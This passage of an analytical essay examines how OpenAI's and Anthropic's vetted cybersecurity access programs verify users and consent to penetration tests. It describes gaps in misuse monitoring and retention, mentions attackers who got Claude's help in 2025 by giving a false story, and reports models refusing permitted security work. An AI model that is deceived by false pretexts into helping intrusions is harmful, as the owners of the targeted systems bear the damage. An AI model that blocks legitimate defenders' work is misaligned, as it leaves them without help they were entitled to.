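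One of OpenAI's own examples shows how much depends on the account. A user asked for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies, small files that can keep a person logged in to websites. Thieves use programs like this to take over accounts. The user didn't say whose computer it was or who had agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, both with standard safeguards and with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the Red user. For this request, OpenAI's approval of the account replaced any claim of permission.

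### What the companies check and what they take on trust

The two programs answer some questions with much better evidence than others:

| Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the applicant a real person or organization? | Government ID, selfie, business registration |
| Does the applicant do security work? | Accreditations, certificates, public records, redacted reports |
| Is the account well protected? | Hardware keys that OpenAI checks, and controls that organizations tell Anthropic they have |
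| Did the owner of this target agree to this test? | The user's confirmation or acceptance of the terms |

Anthropic is careful about the first two. It prefers links it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This avoids the mistake of the deputies in Iowa, who relied on telephone numbers in the letter they were trying to verify. A redacted report protects the client's secrets but is weaker evidence. If it hides the client's name, Anthropic cannot ask the client whether the test took place.

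The programs check some account security measures and rely on applicants' statements for others. OpenAI can verify an individual's hardware key, and Anthropic's software enforces limits on API keys, the codes that let applications use its models. But organizations applying for Red Team access attest that they run background checks and use only devices they control.

Because of these checks, an approved account is far stronger evidence than a typed claim, much like the credential in the Bayes example. But it is still evidence about the applicant in general. A testing firm can be accredited and have honest staff, yet lack permission from the company it is about to attack.

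### An approved tester and the wrong company

Suppose the hired tester's firm has Red Team access and Anthropic's approval to serve clients. Her client sends her a list of the portal's internet addresses that includes one the client gave up last spring. The hosting company has since assigned that address to a small clinic. She gives the list to an agent and starts the test.

The access program does not stop her. Her account is in order, the work fits her tier, and she believes the client authorized every address. The agent may get into the clinic's system within minutes. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and by default its staff can review what its automated systems flag. But a reviewer would see an approved tester attacking a login page, as Anthropic approved her to do, and would have no list of who owns each address.

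Monitoring works better against conduct that no client would order. If the tester copied the clinic's entire patient database, drafted a ransom note or attacked 20 unrelated companies in a week, a reviewer could see that something was wrong without reading her contract.

The program is more useful after the clinic complains. Anthropic knows the firm's legal name and can compare its own records with the time of the break-in. It can then narrow or withdraw the firm's access, since it reserves the right to do so at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies. The firm has much more to lose than an anonymous user, because it cannot simply sign up again with a new email and losing access could cost it business. It therefore has a strong incentive to check its addresses beforehand.

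Records have limits too. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 30 days as the default retention period for Mythos models. If the clinic discovers the break-in after two months, the relevant conversation may be gone. Exemptions also let some organizations use the program without retention.

The tester's mistake would probably not be a crime under the CFAA, because she did not intend it. If she had used Daybreak, she would still have worked "without proper authorization", because that ground in OpenAI's policy doesn't mention intent. An AI company can reasonably be stricter than a criminal court here and suspend the account while it investigates, because a suspension is reversible and the agent may still be running.

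OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions are authorized and to enforce those limits with permission settings. It also encourages them to have an automatic reviewer check an agent's riskier actions before they happen. These precautions help when an agent exceeds its limits on its own, which verifying the user does little to prevent. They would not have protected the clinic, whose address was on the list of authorized systems. Proof of control over the target, like the token placed on a website, could have caught the error, but neither company lists it as a requirement.

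Anthropic already requires a similar proof from applicants who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They must run a command or complete a setup step to prove that they administer the cloud account. This shows who controls the account used to reach Claude, but not who controls the system under attack. Extending the check to targets would be fairly easy for a company testing its own cloud systems, but would take more work for outside testers, whose clients would have to complete the step.

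### Who gets left out

People who work alone lose the most. A freelance penetration tester with a signed scope document has the same legal right to test a portal as a firm with 75 testers, but as an individual she can get only Defense or Blue. If she registers a company, she can use Anthropic's route for smaller firms only once the registration is a year old and she has a second certified tester. A recent CVE credit in the company's name would do instead. That credit shows that the company has found a real flaw, but the contract she already has is better evidence of permission.

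Organizations can supervise their staff and have more to lose from a scandal, which is a fair argument for favoring them. These advantages make a user more likely to be trustworthy, but whether a client agreed to a test doesn't depend on the size of the tester's organization. An AI company could let freelancers into the higher tier for one named target at a time, after the target's owner confirmed the test. This would be slower for the freelancer, but it would give the AI company better evidence of consent than it gets from many accredited firms.

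An applicant's location and customers also matter. Daybreak is not available in every region. Anthropic considers the legal environment where an applicant operates, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns about where a powerful tool might end up are sensible, but an honest hospital security team may get less help because of its country's laws, which it cannot change.

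Governments can restrict access too. Export controls affected Mythos 5 earlier in 2026, and after an interruption Anthropic restored access for a set of US organizations with the government's approval. Anthropic reviews Specialized applicants with the US government, so whether a red team at a European power grid gets access depends partly on how US officials judge it.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also points out that selective access lets the companies make money from models they consider too risky to sell to everyone. Judge Wu worried in *Drew* that a website's owner would end up defining a crime. An AI company has less power, since it cannot send anyone to prison, but it can affect which security firms are able to compete. Anthropic suggested in April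 that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also decide who gets access, with less commercial interest in the result.

Anthropic lets some people outside the program benefit from its models without direct access to them. Anthropic (2026) now offers open-source projects free, regular security scans, and business customers can scan code they own and receive suggested fixes. This may be enough for volunteers who maintain widely used software, but a freelancer hired to attack a client's live portal needs a model that will help her do it.

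### Wrong decisions, privacy and refusals that remain

Both companies make mistakes about whom to approve. Anthropic said it expected the earlier version of its program to decline some eligible applicants. The company now lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. OpenAI has also removed some individual Blue users' access because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

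Even a quick decision can come too late for a company under attack. When Hugging Face needed help during the July break-in, a two-day wait for Defense access would have given the intruding agents two more days. Organizations that expect to need these models in an emergency should apply beforehand.

Approved users also give up privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) says specialists in Anthropic's program accept closer surveillance in return for models without their filters. A bug bounty hunter who has always worked under a pseudonym has to show a passport. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm identity and not to train models, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks*. In a report on Anthropic's wider identity checks, the Miami Herald notes that Illinois law protects the kind of facial data such checks can involve.

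Retention affects clients too. A tester's conversations may describe how to break into her client's systems, and the client might reasonably object to another company keeping those conversations for 30 days. Anthropic is preparing an option that would let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control. Until it is available, testers should tell clients about the retention and get their agreement in the scope document.

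Users who accept all of this still get refusals. Anthropic warns approved members that its filters and models may block permitted work. OpenAI says requests that are "too ambiguous to safely complete" may fail even after approval. An approved tester therefore still has a reason to explain the job clearly, although her explanation now supplements a checked identity.

### The evidence so far

Most of the published evidence about the programs comes from the companies. Anthropic's Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true total is much higher. It suggests that approved defenders used their access well, but it doesn't show how many suitable applicants were not admitted or whether any approved user attacked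 someone.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. That supports the case for access programs, though it is a journalist's summary, not a measurement. Evidence about misuse by approved users is scarcer. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Regular figures on rejections, removals and successful appeals, broken down by tier and region, would let outsiders judge whether the companies exclude too many people or too few.

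### Three applicants for one portal

The hired tester gets the help she needs if her firm has Red Team access and approval for client work. Most intruders would not want to show a passport to get the same access. But a dishonest employee of an approved testing firm already has an account, and a patient state-backed group could spend a year building a small firm with a genuine registration and two certified testers. Building such a firm is much harder than telling Claude a false story, as the attackers did in 2025.

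The former employee could pass every identity check, because he uses his real name, has a real career in security, and sincerely promises to test only systems he has permission to test. As an individual he would get Defense access, which doesn't cover penetration tests, so the filters should stop him from attacking the portal. But they would stop him because he applied alone, and they would also stop a freelancer the company had hired. If he has since joined an approved testing firm, the filters would no longer stop him for that reason, and the model would still have to ask him who at the company knows about the test.
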